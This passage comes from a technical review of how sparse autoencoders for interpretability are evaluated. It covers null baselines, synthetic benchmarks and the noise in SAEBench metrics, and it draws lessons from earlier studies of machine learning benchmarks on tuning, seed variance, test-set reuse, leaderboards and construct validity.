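Here p(t) is token t's share of the latent's total activation in its top examples. A latent that fires on a single token has an entropy of 0, and one that fires equally on eight tokens has an entropy of 3. In trained models, entropy rose in later layers, as expected if latents become more abstract. In random models, it was generally lower, and the latents didn't become more complex with depth. The trained and random SAEs therefore differed in a way that the interpretability scores didn't measure.

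This result rules out the common argument that an SAE must have found concepts the model learned if its labels score well. It has less bearing on comparisons between two SAEs for the same trained model, which is what most papers use the scores for. Heap and colleagues also don't claim that SAEs find nothing more in trained models than in random ones.

Some earlier studies did find differences between trained and random models. Anthropic found in 2023 that interpretability scores distinguished trained one-layer models from random ones, which fits the wider gap in small Pythia models. Karvonen, Wright and colleagues (2024) found that SAEs extracted far more meaningful structure from trained chess models than from random ones. Heap and colleagues reply that language differs from chess, because a word such as "serendipitous" is both rare and meaningful, whereas a useful chess concept such as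 a knight fork need not be rare. A network that only preserves rare patterns would then preserve meaning in text but not in chess.

Other replies were informal. A commenter in the forum thread *Can somebody ELI5 how much I should update on the recent SAE* reports that Adam Karvonen, Samuel Marks and others accepted the results but thought the scoring procedure partly explained them. This account is second-hand, but it fits the entropy results, since single-word latents are about the easiest to label.

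### Dictionaries with frozen parts

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, kept the trained model and randomised parts of the SAE. They built three null baselines:

- With a frozen decoder, every latent keeps a random direction, and training can change only when it fires.
- With a frozen encoder, random numbers determine what each latent responds to, and training adjusts the firing thresholds and the directions.
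- With a soft-frozen decoder, directions can move, but only while their cosine similarity to the random starting direction is at least 0.8, an angle of at most 37 degrees.

The idea for the soft freeze came from watching an ordinary SAE as it trained. After 5 percent of training, its explained variance was 0.80, close to the final 0.86, although most directions had hardly moved.

These are the results for BatchTopK SAEs with an L0 of 160 at layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, averaged over three seeds:

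| Dictionary | Explained variance | Probing with one latent | Causal editing (RAVEL) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.720 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.728 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.570 | 0.692 | 0.554 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.475 | 0.638 | 0.641 |

In their summary, Korznikov and colleagues report that the nulls scored 0.87 against the trained SAE's 0.90 on automated interpretability, 0.69 against 0.72 on sparse probing, and 0.73 against 0.72 on causal editing. But the 0.69 comes from the frozen decoder, which did badly at editing, and the 0.73 comes from the soft-frozen decoder, which did worse at probing. No single null matched the trained SAE on every metric, so choosing the best null separately for each one makes the nulls look stronger than they are.

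Their own significance tests also favour the trained SAEs. Across two SAE designs and three layers in two models, the trained SAE was significantly better in all 30 comparisons on explained variance, 21 on probing and 20 on editing. The remaining results don't show that the SAEs performed equally well, because a test with three seeds can easily miss a real difference.

Eight of the ten apparent ties in editing come from two layers where editing hardly worked with any method. An edit that changes nothing scores about 0.5 on RAVEL, and the trained BatchTopK SAE scored only 0.512 at layer 19 of Gemma 2 2B and 0.533 in Llama 3 8B. A null could therefore come close to the trained SAE without making a useful edit. At layer 12, where editing did work, only the soft-frozen decoder scored about as well as the trained SAE.

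The soft-frozen decoder is also less random than it sounds. A direction with a cosine similarity of 0.8 to its starting point r can be written as

    d = 0.8·r + 0.6·u

where u is any direction at right angles to r. In Gemma 2 2B's 2,304 dimensions, a random r is almost at right angles to any given concept, so training can point u at the concept and reach a similarity of about 0.6. Two random directions typically have a similarity of about 0.02. Korznikov and colleagues calculate that the chance of a given concept lying within the permitted range of any latent is below 10⁻³¹⁵. This shows that the latents can't match a concept closely, but they can still learn a good deal about it.

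Results under tighter limits suggest that the freedom to learn a direction matters for editing. When each direction had to keep a similarity of at least 0.95 to its random start, the learned part could be at most 0.31 of its length, and the editing score was 0.681. With the same kind of random start and no learning, the score was 0.562. Probing scores hardly depended on the limit.

### What each test ignores

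Freezing the decoder is a mild handicap in some tests. Chanin took a Gemma Scope SAE and shuffled its decoder, so that every latent got another latent's direction. Chanin also made an SAE with random weights throughout and gave it the same L0 as the original:

| Test | Original | Shuffled decoder | All random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse probing, five latents | 0.858 | 0.857 | 0.744 |
| Probing on 113 datasets, five latents | 0.881 | 0.881 | 0.745 |
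| Automated interpretability | 0.790 | 0.790 | 0.694 |
| RAVEL | 0.697 | 0.290 | 0.291 |
| SCR, ten latents | 0.208 | −0.002 | −0.002 |
| TPP, ten latents | 0.046 | 0.004 | 0.002 |

Probing and interpretability tests use only the latents' values, so shuffling the decoder doesn't change their results. An SAE with a frozen decoder can still learn everything these tests measure. The frozen encoder is a better null for these tests. It did worse, with a probing score of 0.638 against 0.721, and only about 30 percent of its latents scored above 0.7 on interpretability.

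The fully random SAE scored much lower than the original on all six tests, so the benchmarks can distinguish a trained dictionary from noise. But the useful range of scores can be narrow. In SAEBench's interpretability test, a judge that always answers "no" scores about 71 percent. The random SAE's 69.4 percent is therefore roughly what a judge could get without reading the label, and the good SAE scores only ten points higher.

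Korznikov and colleagues present their work as a criticism of evaluation methods rather than a verdict on SAEs. They recommend that anyone proposing a new design train all three nulls on the same data, score them on the same metrics, use several seeds where possible and look at the gap on each metric separately. This quadruples the number of training runs, but each of theirs took about 12 hours on one data-centre graphics card, so many groups could do this.

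### How SynthSAEBench makes its data

Null baselines can show that a score is too easy to get, but not that a higher score means a better dictionary. For that, researchers need to know the true directions. SynthSAEBench provides 16,384 of them in a space of 768 dimensions. To make one activation, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's program:

1. draws a random number for each feature, with slight correlations between features, and switches on those whose number exceeds a threshold
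2. applies a hierarchy to 10,880 of the features, in which a specific feature can be active only if its more general parent is, and at most one of a parent's children can be active
3. gives each active feature a random strength, which also depends on the parent's strength
4. multiplies each feature's direction by its strength and adds up the results, plus a constant vector

The hierarchy might allow "golden retriever" to be active only when "dog" is active and "poodle" is not. Before the hierarchy applies, a feature with a threshold of 1.96 would be active 2.5 percent of the time. Some features are hundreds of times more common than others, as some words are, and an average activation has 34 active features.

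Chanin and Garriga-Alonso gave their SAEs only 4,096 latents because they expect real models to have more features than any SAE has latents. They score recovery in two main ways. The mean correlation coefficient (MCC) is the score that Song and colleagues use to compare two dictionaries one to one, with the true directions in place of the second dictionary. F1 concerns when latents fire:

    F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

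Suppose a feature is active in 160 activations, and its latent fires in 100, of which 80 are correct. Precision is 80/100, recall is 80/160, and F1 is 0.62. If the latent fired more often, it would miss fewer cases but have more false positives. An SAE with a high L0 can therefore have good directions and a high MCC but a poor F1, because its latents fire too often.

Nobody can fully check how realistic the data is, because nobody knows how many features a real model has or how strongly they are correlated. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso did estimate one property, the cosine similarity between a feature and its closest neighbour. It averages about 0.15, roughly what they would expect from a billion features in a model as wide as Gemma 2 2B.

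Korznikov and colleagues made a smaller test with 3,200 features in 100 dimensions, with 20 active on average. When some features were much more common than others, all four SAE designs explained about 71 percent of the variance. TopK recovered 43 percent of the features, while BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka recovered only 7 to 9 percent, mostly the most common ones. This is good evidence that an SAE can explain most of the variance while missing most of the features. Korznikov and colleagues argue that a more realistic test would only be harder, but that seems doubtful because so many directions in only 100 dimensions overlap heavily. By a rough calculation, a feature's closest neighbour has a similarity of about 0.36, more than twice the figure in SynthSAEBench.

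Korznikov and colleagues also ran the same four designs on SynthSAEBench, where TopK again did best and Matryoshka came last. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso had found Matryoshka best on the same data. They hadn't included TopK, but Matryoshka beat both BatchTopK and JumpReLU in their comparison. Korznikov and colleagues kept the settings from their smaller test and used a different recovery score, which takes the closest latent for each feature without one-to-one pairing. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso used a modified Matryoshka loss that revives more dead latents. When training settings differ like this, the results don't establish which design is better, even with known answers and a shared data generator.

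### How much a score changes when nothing else does

Chanin, who co-wrote SAEBench, audited six of its tests in May 2026: the original sparse probing test, a later version of that test with 113 datasets, automated interpretability, RAVEL, SCR and TPP. The audit left out absorption, which measures one specific fault, and unlearning, which needs chat models.

Many of these tests involve random choices, such as which latents to label or how to split the data. Chanin ran each test five times on one Gemma Scope SAE with 65,536 latents, changing only the random seed, so any difference between a test's five scores is noise.

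The standard deviation of the five scores, s, shows how large a gap between two SAEs has to be before it means anything. If each SAE gets one run, both scores contain noise, and the noise in their difference is larger:

    standard deviation of the difference = √(s² + s²) ≈ 1.41·s

If researchers knew the true amount of noise, a gap of 1.96 times this figure would be enough for 95 percent confidence. Five runs give only a rough estimate, so Chanin uses the stricter multiplier of 2.78 from the t-distribution with four degrees of freedom:

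    smallest reliable difference ≈ 2.78 × 1.41·s ≈ 3.93·s

| Test | Average score | s | Smallest reliable difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probing on 113 datasets, five latents | 0.800 | 0.002 | 0.008 |
| Automated interpretability | 0.839 | 0.004 | 0.016 |
| SCR, ten latents | 0.174 | 0.008 | 0.031 |
| TPP, 50 latents | 0.094 | 0.021 | 0.083 |

For the stable probing test, the smallest reliable difference is 3.93 × 0.002, or about 0.008, so scores of 0.800 and 0.810 are reliably different. For TPP with 50 latents, it is 3.93 × 0.021, or about 0.083, so an SAE would have to score about 0.177, nearly double the average, to be reliably better than average in a single run. With 20 latents, the setting Karvonen and colleagues used for their main results, s is 0.016 and the smallest reliable difference is 0.063, which is larger than the average score of 0.045.

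Averaging several runs lowers the threshold, though less than Chanin states. Chanin's formula for n runs per SAE multiplies s by √(2/n) and by the t-value for 2n − 2 degrees of freedom. The result is about 2.3·s for three runs and 1.5·s for five, but the paper reports 1.6·s and 1.0·s. With five runs each, the threshold for TPP with 50 latents falls from 0.083 to about 0.031.

The thresholds are only a rough guide for other dictionaries. Chanin repeated the exercise on a smaller Gemma Scope SAE, one for GPT-2 small and one from Llama Scope. The same tests were generally noisy, but s differed by up to a factor of about two. It differed more for SCR with 500 latents, where it was 0.007 in Llama Scope and 0.060 in GPT-2 small.

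The noise doesn't seem to come from a faulty copy of the benchmark. Karvonen and colleagues had published their result files, so Chanin could compare scores for the same SAE. All the scores agreed to within 0.012 except SCR with 500 latents, which differed by 0.042.

### Scores that fall during training

Chanin next trained four SAEs on 1.5 billion tokens each and scored them at intervals during training. Two were BatchTopK and two were Matryoshka, with 50 or 100 active latents per token. Scores for reconstruction, both probing tests, automated interpretability and RAVEL's main measure improved steadily.

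As training continued, SCR with 500 latents and TPP with 50 or more fell for all four SAEs, so someone relying on these scores would stop training early. TPP with ten latents or fewer rose for all four. SCR fell for both BatchTopK SAEs even with ten latents, by 0.065 and 0.033 per billion tokens. At the faster rate, a score would drop by 0.09 over the 1.4 billion tokens that Chanin used for the estimate, which is about three times the smallest reliable difference.

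This argument holds only if more training makes an SAE better, which isn't certain. SAEBench found that SAEs with better reconstruction don't always separate concepts better, and training might actually spread a concept over more latents. The case against SCR and TPP is stronger because both also did badly on artificial data, where Chanin could measure quality directly.

### Rankings against known features

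For that test, Chanin trained 35 SAEs on SynthSAEBench, covering five designs at seven values of L0, and built artificial versions of probing, SCR and TPP. A probing task might be to detect whether feature 1,347 is active. Other tasks combine two or three features, since a human concept such as "the letter L" might correspond to separate features for uppercase and lowercase. Automated interpretability and RAVEL need real text, so Chanin couldn't test them this way.

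Chanin then used rank correlation to compare each test's ranking of the SAEs with their ranking by MCC. A correlation of 1 means the same order, 0 means no relationship and −1 means the reverse order.

| Test | Few latents | 100 latents | 500 latents |
|---|---|---|---|
| SCR | +0.65 (ten) | −0.15 | −0.64 |
| TPP | −0.03 (ten) | +0.46 | +0.60 |

SCR ranks SAEs fairly well with ten latents, but with 500 it tends to put the worse ones first. TPP's ranking with ten latents is unrelated to MCC, and the larger settings that agree better with MCC are among those where scores fall during training. TPP's rankings also agree with MCC at least as well on tasks about rare features that the SAEs have no room for as on tasks about features they could be expected to learn. This suggests that TPP measures something other than how well an SAE captures its features. Probing does much better, with correlations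 of 0.48 to 0.87 on tasks about features the SAEs could be expected to learn.

Chanin also built a perfect dictionary from the 4,096 most common true directions and gave it the exact strength of each feature. With ten latents removed, it had a lower SCR score than 11 of the 35 trained SAEs. This may be because a perfect dictionary needs only one or two latents for the misleading cue, so removing ten also removes features the classifier needs. Nobody seems to have tested this explanation, but it could also account for why SCR scores get worse as more latents are removed.

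Chanin changed how often features fire and how much their strengths vary, and SCR's rank correlation with MCC ranged from 0.90 to −0.10 across these versions. This is weak evidence that the changes affected the correlation, because each version had just five trained SAEs and one seed, and a correlation among five items can vary that much by chance.

Chanin advises researchers to stop using SCR and TPP. Without them, Matryoshka SAEs would lead on three SAEBench metrics from the original comparison (absorption, RAVEL and sparse probing) instead of five. The remaining results still support the finding that Matryoshka SAEs separate concepts well, but the evidence is weaker.

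### Telling similar dictionaries apart

Most papers propose a small change to an existing design, so a useful benchmark has to detect small improvements. Chanin trained four versions of a Matryoshka SAE that differed only in how many nested slices each training step used, from one to four. Training each version with three seeds and scoring each run at nine checkpoints gave 108 scores per metric.

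Chanin split the variation in each metric into differences between versions, between seeds and between checkpoints. Versions accounted for more than 20 percent of the variation in only seven of 34 metrics. In simulations with pure noise, they exceeded that share less than once in a thousand tries. Four of the seven metrics measure reconstruction or how many latents are alive. The other three are RAVEL's main measure and the 113-dataset probing test with one and with five latents. For TPP with 50 latents, the version accounted for 5 percent of the variation, the seed for 17 percent and the checkpoint for 78 percent.

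For nine metrics, including SCR with ten latents, each of the three seeds produced a different winner. Someone who trained each version once and published the result could therefore have reported any of three winners, depending on the seed. Chanin points out that this isn't separate evidence against the metrics, because three winners picked at random would all differ 38 percent of the time.

The four versions might also be about equally good, and if so, a valid test shouldn't separate them. With every seed, the one-slice version scored best on explained variance and the two-slice version scored best on probing across 113 datasets with five latents. These consistent results still don't show which version learned better features. When Chanin compared the four very different SAEs from the longer training runs, metrics agreed moderately on the ranking, with an average rank correlation of 0.44,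 compared with 0.08 for the four similar versions.

### Why the larger probing test did best

The 113-dataset test comes from *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, and SAEBench added it after publication. Chanin credits its reliability to two choices. First, it uses many more datasets than the original test's five, so an odd result on one of them affects the average much less. Second, it tries several strengths of regularisation, which limits how closely a classifier can fit its training data, and keeps the one that works best on held-out examples, so the score depends less on an arbitrary setting. With one latent, s was 0.001, compared with 0.009 for the original test.

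The test still has serious weaknesses. It ignores the decoder, so an SAE could score excellently and be useless for steering or removing a concept. An all-random SAE scores 0.745, which someone could mistake for a weak but real result. With 16 latents, a different Matryoshka version came out best for each seed. Chanin's check on artificial data also used 92 simple tasks instead of the 113 real ones, and the scores bunched near the top. With 16 latents, almost every SAE had an accuracy above 0.99 on single features, although their MCC ranged from 0.56 to 0.79.

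Ordinary classifiers also did at least as well as SAEs on these datasets. So while a reliable probing score can help researchers choose between SAEs, it doesn't show that the highest-scoring SAE is worth using for detection.

Chanin suggests using more datasets in the other tests too, and choosing latents in a repeatable way. On the Gemma Scope SAE with 65,536 latents, labelling the same 1,000 latents every time cut the noise in automated interpretability from 0.004 to 0.002. This is easy when testing one SAE repeatedly, but the same index number refers to different latents in different SAEs, so comparisons between SAEs need another rule for choosing latents.

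### How far to trust the audit

The evidence about noise is the most reliable, because it covers four dictionaries from three model families and doesn't depend on any theory of what a good SAE is. The training experiments all used layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B. The four longer runs had one seed each, and the Matryoshka SAEs had only 300 million training tokens, so they may still have been improving. Three seeds are also the minimum for separating seed noise from real differences, so the percentages are imprecise.

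Chanin co-wrote SAEBench, so is unlikely to have misunderstood its tests in the audit and has no obvious motive for exaggerating their faults. But Chanin also co-wrote SynthSAEBench, which supplies the known answers, so an independent check would ideally use someone else's artificial data. The other SAEBench developers don't seem to have published a reply to the audit. Its code and SAEs are public, and the repeated runs took only about 40 hours on one graphics card plus $30 in fees for a labelling model, so others could repeat that part cheaply.

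## What studies of machine learning benchmarks found

Interpretability benchmarks are only a few years old, and few people have tried to repeat their results. Researchers in image recognition, language modelling and reinforcement learning have used shared benchmarks for much longer, and some have rerun well-known comparisons, rebuilt test sets or measured how easily a ranking changes.

*Are We Learning Yet?* (Liao, Taori and colleagues, 2021) reviewed 107 surveys of evaluation problems in these and other fields, and sorted the problems by whether they affect internal or external validity. A result has internal validity if the comparison is sound for one dataset and one metric. Weak baselines, faulty code and overuse of a test set threaten it. External validity means that progress on that dataset and metric carries over to other problems, including the one people care about.

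SAE research has had trouble with both internal and external validity. Heimersheim's first comparison of clustering with SAEs lacked internal validity because it mixed two formulas for explained variance. SCR's main problem is external validity, since even a correct run can rank worse dictionaries above better ones.

### Gains that shrank under equal tuning

In 2017, most language models were recurrent networks, which process text one word at a time. The usual baseline was the LSTM, a design from 1997. Researchers compared models by perplexity, the exponential of the prediction loss. A perplexity of 60 means a model is as uncertain as if it were choosing between 60 equally likely words, so lower is better.

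Published results on the Penn Treebank, a small standard collection of text, suggested that newer designs were ahead of the LSTM. In 2016, an LSTM with 28 million parameters scored 69.0 (lower is better). A recurrent highway network with 24 million scored 65.4, and a design found by automated search scored 64.0 with 25 million. Melis, Dyer and Blunsom (2017), in *On the State of the Art of Evaluation in Neural Language Models*, gave all three designs the same budget of 24 million parameters and used an automatic tuner to choose settings such as the learning rate. All three improved on their published scores, but the LSTM improved most and came first with 58.3, followed by the automatically found design with 59.7 and the highway network with 62.2.

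Melis and colleagues also retrained the best models with new random seeds. Perplexity varied by about 0.4, and they concluded that a gap of 1.0 was reliable. The LSTM also won on a second dataset, but on a third, where models predict single characters, it was almost tied with the highway network. They couldn't rule out that their setup favoured LSTMs, but thought it more likely that the highway network's developers had tuned their design more thoroughly than the LSTM in the original comparison. *Regularizing and Optimizing LSTM Language Models* (2017) independently found that a well-tuned LSTM could beat the more complex designs, which supports this explanation. The question soon lost its practical importance because the Transformer replaced all three designs in language modelling.

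A similar correction followed in metric learning, where a network learns to place similar images close together. Papers often reported more than twice the accuracy of the contrastive loss, a training method from 2006. Musgrave, Belongie and Lim (2020), in *A Metric Learning Reality Check*, retrained old and new methods with the same network, the same image processing and the same tuning procedure. They ran 50 rounds of tuning for each method without looking at the test set, then averaged ten training runs. These are some of their results, as the percentage of test images whose nearest neighbour belongs to the same class:

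| Method | Year | Birds | Cars | Products |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contrastive loss | 2006 | 68.1 | 81.8 | 73.1 |
| Triplet loss | 2006 | 64.2 | 79.1 | 72.7 |
| CosFace | 2018 | 67.3 | 85.5 | 75.8 |
| ArcFace | 2019 | 67.5 | 85.4 | 76.2 |
| SoftTriple | 2019 | 67.3 | 84.5 | 76.1 |

The oldest method scored highest on the bird dataset and was within four points of the best method on the other two. There was some progress, but far less than a doubling.

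The earlier papers had several flaws. Some numbers for the old methods seem to come from a 2016 paper whose code would have compared only 16 of the 496 possible pairs in a batch of 32 images. Most later papers copied these low scores without running the old methods. One widely cited paper used a newer network than its competitors. Before any metric learning, that network scored 48.7 on birds, compared with 41.1 for the competitors' network. Most papers also chose their settings using test scores.

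Normalised mutual information, one of the field's standard metrics, would have failed a null baseline test because an untrained network can score highly on it. The metric measures how well clusters of images match the true classes, and people often report it on a scale from 0 to 100. Musgrave and colleagues found that networks with random weights scored 73 to 81 on the products dataset, which has about 20,000 classes, but only 14 to 24 on the other two datasets, which have about 200 each.

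Liao and colleagues list similar cases in many fields. In recommender systems, a well-tuned version of an old method beat all the newer ones. In information retrieval, a method from 2004 did better than every neural method up to 2019. Unequal tuning was one of the most common failures they found, probably because researchers have much more reason to tune their own method than the methods they compare it with.

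### How much scores vary between runs

In reinforcement learning, a program learns by trial and error, for example to make a simulated animal run. Henderson, Islam and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters*, trained the same algorithm ten times, changing only the random seed, and split the runs into two groups of five. The groups' average learning curves looked as though they came from different algorithms, and a statistical test gave a p-value of 0.0016. This is evidence that five seeds can mislead, but one split out of 126 possible ones doesn't show how often they do. A follow-up, *How Many Random Seeds?* (2018), notes that every paper Henderson and colleagues had reviewed used five seeds or fewer.

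Different code for the same algorithm also gave very different results. Henderson and colleagues ran three public versions of the algorithm TRPO on the running task with the same settings and got average scores of 1,939, 834 and 205. A researcher who used the third version as a baseline could easily beat it with a method worse than the first version. The ranking of algorithms also depended on the task. Another algorithm, DDPG, was the best of four on the running task but the worst on a hopping task.

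Bouthillier, Delaunay and colleagues (2021), in *Accounting for Variance in Machine Learning Benchmarks*, measured how much different sources of randomness affected results on five tasks, including image classification, sentiment analysis and predicting how molecules bind. For each source, they trained 200 times, varying only that source. The choice of examples for the training and test data usually caused the most variance. The random starting weights, which researchers vary most often, generally caused less than half as much. Repeating the hyperparameter search caused about as much variance as changing the starting weights.

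More seeds can't fix a problem that all the runs share. If a researcher tunes a method once and then trains it k times, any luck in the tuning affects every run. The average then has this variance:

    variance of the average = σ²/k + ρ·σ²·(k − 1)/k

Here σ² is the variance of a single run and ρ is the correlation between runs. If ρ is 0.1, the average of 50 runs has a variance of 0.118σ², about the same as the average of 8 or 9 independent runs. Even a million runs would be no better than ten independent ones. Bouthillier and colleagues recommend varying as many random choices as possible in each run, since this lowers ρ without extra compute. Repeating the tuning 100 times as well would be better still, but in their experiments this took 1,070 hours, compared with 21 hours for tuning once.

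They then simulated how often researchers would draw the wrong conclusion. Under the simplest rule, a researcher runs each method once and accepts the new one if it wins by about as much as published improvements usually do. This rule accepted about 10 percent of methods that were no better and missed about 75 percent of real improvements. Under a better rule, the researcher compares the methods over many paired runs and accepts the new one if it wins at least 75 percent of the time, allowing for chance. The corresponding error rates were about 5 and 30 percent. The exact rates depend on the threshold for a meaningful improvement, which is partly a judgement.

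Recent work on anomaly detection supports the point about tuning. *Why Ranking Anomaly Detection Algorithms Isn't as Reliable as You May Think* (2026) found that the choice of settings and the number of datasets added much more uncertainty to rankings than seeds or metrics did. Most of its seven algorithms came first in some versions of the benchmark, though consistently weak ones rarely became competitive. Their average ranks ran only from 3.37 to 4.88, so small changes could easily reorder them.

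Chanin's noise estimates for SAEs, which come from repeating a test or changing the training seed, are therefore probably too low for comparing designs. They leave out variation from the choice of learning rate, sparsity penalty and training text.

### A second ImageNet

ImageNet is a large collection of labelled photographs, and much of the progress in image recognition in the 2010s consisted of better scores on its test images. People suspected that years of tuning on the same images had adapted models to them. To check, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues made a new test set for *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019). They took photographs from the same website and a similar period, and hired workers from the same service to check the labels under the original instructions. They also made a new test set for CIFAR-10, a smaller benchmark.

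Every model did worse on the new images, by 11 to 14 percentage points on ImageNet and 3 to 15 on CIFAR-10. But the order of the models hardly changed. New scores closely followed a straight line, which for ImageNet was

    new accuracy = 1.11 × old accuracy − 20.2

By this formula, models with old scores of 70 and 80 percent would get 57.5 and 68.6 percent on the new images. Both scores fall, but the gap grows from 10 points to 11.1. On CIFAR-10 the slope was 1.69, so each one-point gain on the old test set corresponded, on average, to a gain of 1.69 points on the new one.

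Recht and colleagues divide the drop into three parts:

    drop = effect of reusing the old test set
         + difference in difficulty between the two sets
         + chance

Chance can explain only about one percentage point of the drop in accuracy, because the new ImageNet test has 10,000 images. Later models lost less accuracy than earlier ones, whereas reuse of the old test would have affected later models most, since their developers had the most opportunity to learn from earlier scores. The main cause must therefore be slightly harder images, even though the researchers had tried to copy the original procedure. When they kept only the easiest candidate images, accuracy returned almost exactly to its old level.

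ImageNet scores therefore usually showed which of two models was better, but they were higher than the models' accuracy on new photographs. Later studies of other popular benchmarks, including more than 100 competitions on the website Kaggle, also found little or no overfitting from reuse. Liao and colleagues note that most of this evidence concerns classification, and that tests where models predict a number may be more vulnerable to overfitting.

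Model rankings that are stable across two sets of similar photographs may not hold for a different task. For example, models that do better on ImageNet are not reliably better starting points for reading chest X-rays.

### Why reusing a test set can mislead

A test set is a sample, and some models do better on it by luck. If researchers fix k models before seeing any scores and test them all on n examples, the largest error among them grows very slowly with k. If they can use earlier scores to design later models, the error can grow much faster in the worst case. Leaving out constant factors, the two scales are:

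    models fixed in advance:      √(log k / n)
    models based on past scores:  √(k / n)

With 10,000 examples and 1,000 models, the first is about 0.03 and the second about 0.32.

A simple way of cheating shows where the difference comes from. Suppose someone submits 1,000 sets of random answers to a test of 10,000 yes-or-no questions and keeps the best set. Each set typically gets between 49 and 51 percent right. The best would get about 51.6 percent, so choosing it gains little.

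But the scores also contain information about the correct answers. A set that scores 50.4 percent matches them slightly more than half the time, and reversing every answer in a set that scores 49.6 percent makes it score 50.4 percent. The cheater reverses the sets that scored below 50 percent, then takes a majority vote of all 1,000 on each question. The tiny advantages add up, and the combined answers get about 60 percent right. On new questions, the same procedure would be no better than guessing.

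One defence is the Ladder, a leaderboard that Avrim Blum and Moritz Hardt proposed in 2015. It shows a new score only if a submission beats the previous best by a set margin, and otherwise repeats the previous best. With a margin of two percentage points, nearly all of the 1,000 random submissions would get the same reply, so the cheater would have almost nothing to combine. But the Ladder also hides real improvements smaller than the margin. It works only if the organisers keep the answers secret, as they do for MIB's leaderboards. It would not work for people who run SAEBench on their own computers, because they can see every score.

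In practice, researchers do much better than the worst case, probably for several reasons. They are trying to build a good model, not to extract the answers, and an idea that helps only on one test set is less likely to survive when others use it elsewhere. Many models are also similar, and luck that helps two models equally doesn't affect which one wins, so rankings can be reliable even when the scores are too high. For example, if two models disagree about only 5 percent of 10,000 images, the standard deviation of the difference between their scores is about 0.2 percentage points. It would be about 0.6 if their mistakes were unrelated and both had an accuracy of 75 percent. Hardt's later book on the science of benchmarks also emphasises that rankings have held up better than scores. Liao and colleagues are more cautious, and take the lack of overfitting as a sign that researchers still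 don't fully understand why common practice works.

### Private tests and public scores

Selective reporting can distort a benchmark even when no one adapts a model to it. On the website Chatbot Arena, people compare two anonymous answers to a question, and the site scores each model from their votes. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) found in *The Leaderboard Illusion* that some companies could test many versions of a model in private and choose which one to publish. They found 27 private versions from Meta on the site between January and March 2025, ten from Google and none from academic labs.

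To test how much choosing the best of several scores could matter, Singh and colleagues submitted two identical copies of a model under different names. One scored 1,052 and the other 1,069, with four other models in between. Each score had a margin of error of roughly 20 points, so the difference was well within chance, but a company could publish only the higher score. By a rough calculation, the best of 27 identical copies would score about 20 points too high on average. Meta's versions were presumably not identical, so some of the gain from choosing the best would have reflected a better model. Singh and colleagues couldn't see the private scores, so they don't know how much Meta gained.

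Access to the test questions was also unequal. Google's models received an estimated 19.2 percent of all the data and OpenAI's 20.4 percent, while 83 open-weight models together received 29.7 percent. When Singh and colleagues raised the share of Arena data in a model's training from zero to 70 percent, its win rate on a test built from similar questions rose from 23.5 to 49.9 percent, with little benefit on other tasks. Many of these researchers worked at Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard, and they acknowledge this. But the experiment with identical copies doesn't depend on their view of the competition, and anyone with access could repeat it.

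They recommend publishing every score, including those from private tests, and limiting how many versions a company can test at once. Neither is easy in SAE research, where people run most benchmarks themselves and nobody else knows how many attempts they made. Selecting the best run can greatly inflate the score on a noisy metric. With the noise Chanin measured for TPP with 50 latents, the best of five runs would be about 0.024 too high on average, a quarter of the typical score. Reporting every seed avoids this, as does committing to a seed in advance.

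### Rankings that depend on the choice of tasks

When a benchmark combines several tasks, the choice of tasks can determine which model wins. In *The Benchmark Lottery*, Dehghani, Tay and colleagues (2021) ranked about 55 models by their scores on every possible set of four of the eight language tasks in SuperGLUE. Across the 70 sets, six different models came first, and there were nearly 60 different top threes. Some of these models may have been almost equally good, in which case it hardly matters which one wins. But the developers of each of the six could have published a plausible benchmark that their model won.

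*JumpStart Your Policy Learning with Lessons from 160,000 Training Runs* (2026) found a similar problem in continuous control, where programs learn movements. Benchmarks with 10 to 15 combinations of environment and dataset, the size used in earlier papers, had a different winner from the full benchmark about 20 to 25 percent of the time. Adding more tasks made the ranking more stable, but a moderate random search could still find sets of tasks that favoured a particular algorithm.

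More varied tasks can instead make a benchmark's ranking less stable. Suppose model A beats model B on two tasks and loses on the third, and the benchmark adds up each model's ranks, with the lowest total winning. A's ranks are 1, 1 and 2, and B's are 2, 2 and 1, so A wins with 4 to B's 5. Then two more models are added that lose to both A and B on the first two tasks but place between them on the third. A's ranks become 1, 1 and 4, for a total of 6, while B still has 5. B now wins, although neither model has changed. This couldn't happen if A had beaten B on all three tasks.

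In 2024, Guanhua Zhang and Moritz Hardt compared benchmarks to elections in which the tasks vote for models. They found that the more the tasks in a benchmark disagreed about which models were best, the more its overall ranking changed for irrelevant reasons. Averaging scores instead of ranks can avoid this problem, but the result then depends on the scale of each task's scores. SAEBench avoids both problems by reporting its metrics separately.

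Liao and colleagues examined 103 papers from four major conferences between 2016 and 2021 and found that more than 65 percent used three datasets or fewer. The papers used an average of 4.1 datasets and 2.2 metrics. *Evaluation Gaps in Machine Learning Practice* (2022) also cites a 2021 study by Koch and colleagues, which found that research fields seemed to be relying on fewer datasets over time. Using fewer datasets makes results easier to compare, but a flaw in one dataset can then affect a whole field. SAE researchers take a similar risk when they rely on Gemma Scope.

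### Whether a benchmark measures what its name suggests

Even a stable ranking on many tasks is of little use if the tasks measure the wrong thing. Psychologists have long had this problem with traits such as personality, which they can't observe directly. A test has construct validity if its scores are good evidence about the trait or ability it is supposed to measure.

Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what Matters*, had 29 experts review 445 benchmarks for language models from leading conferences. They found that:

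- 78.2 percent of the papers defined what they were measuring, but 47.8 percent of those definitions were contested
- 53.4 percent gave evidence that the benchmark measured it
- 16.0 percent used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results

These percentages are approximate. Two reviewers independently assessed a sample of 46 papers, and their agreement averaged 0.524 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The review covers only conference papers with certain words in the title or abstract.

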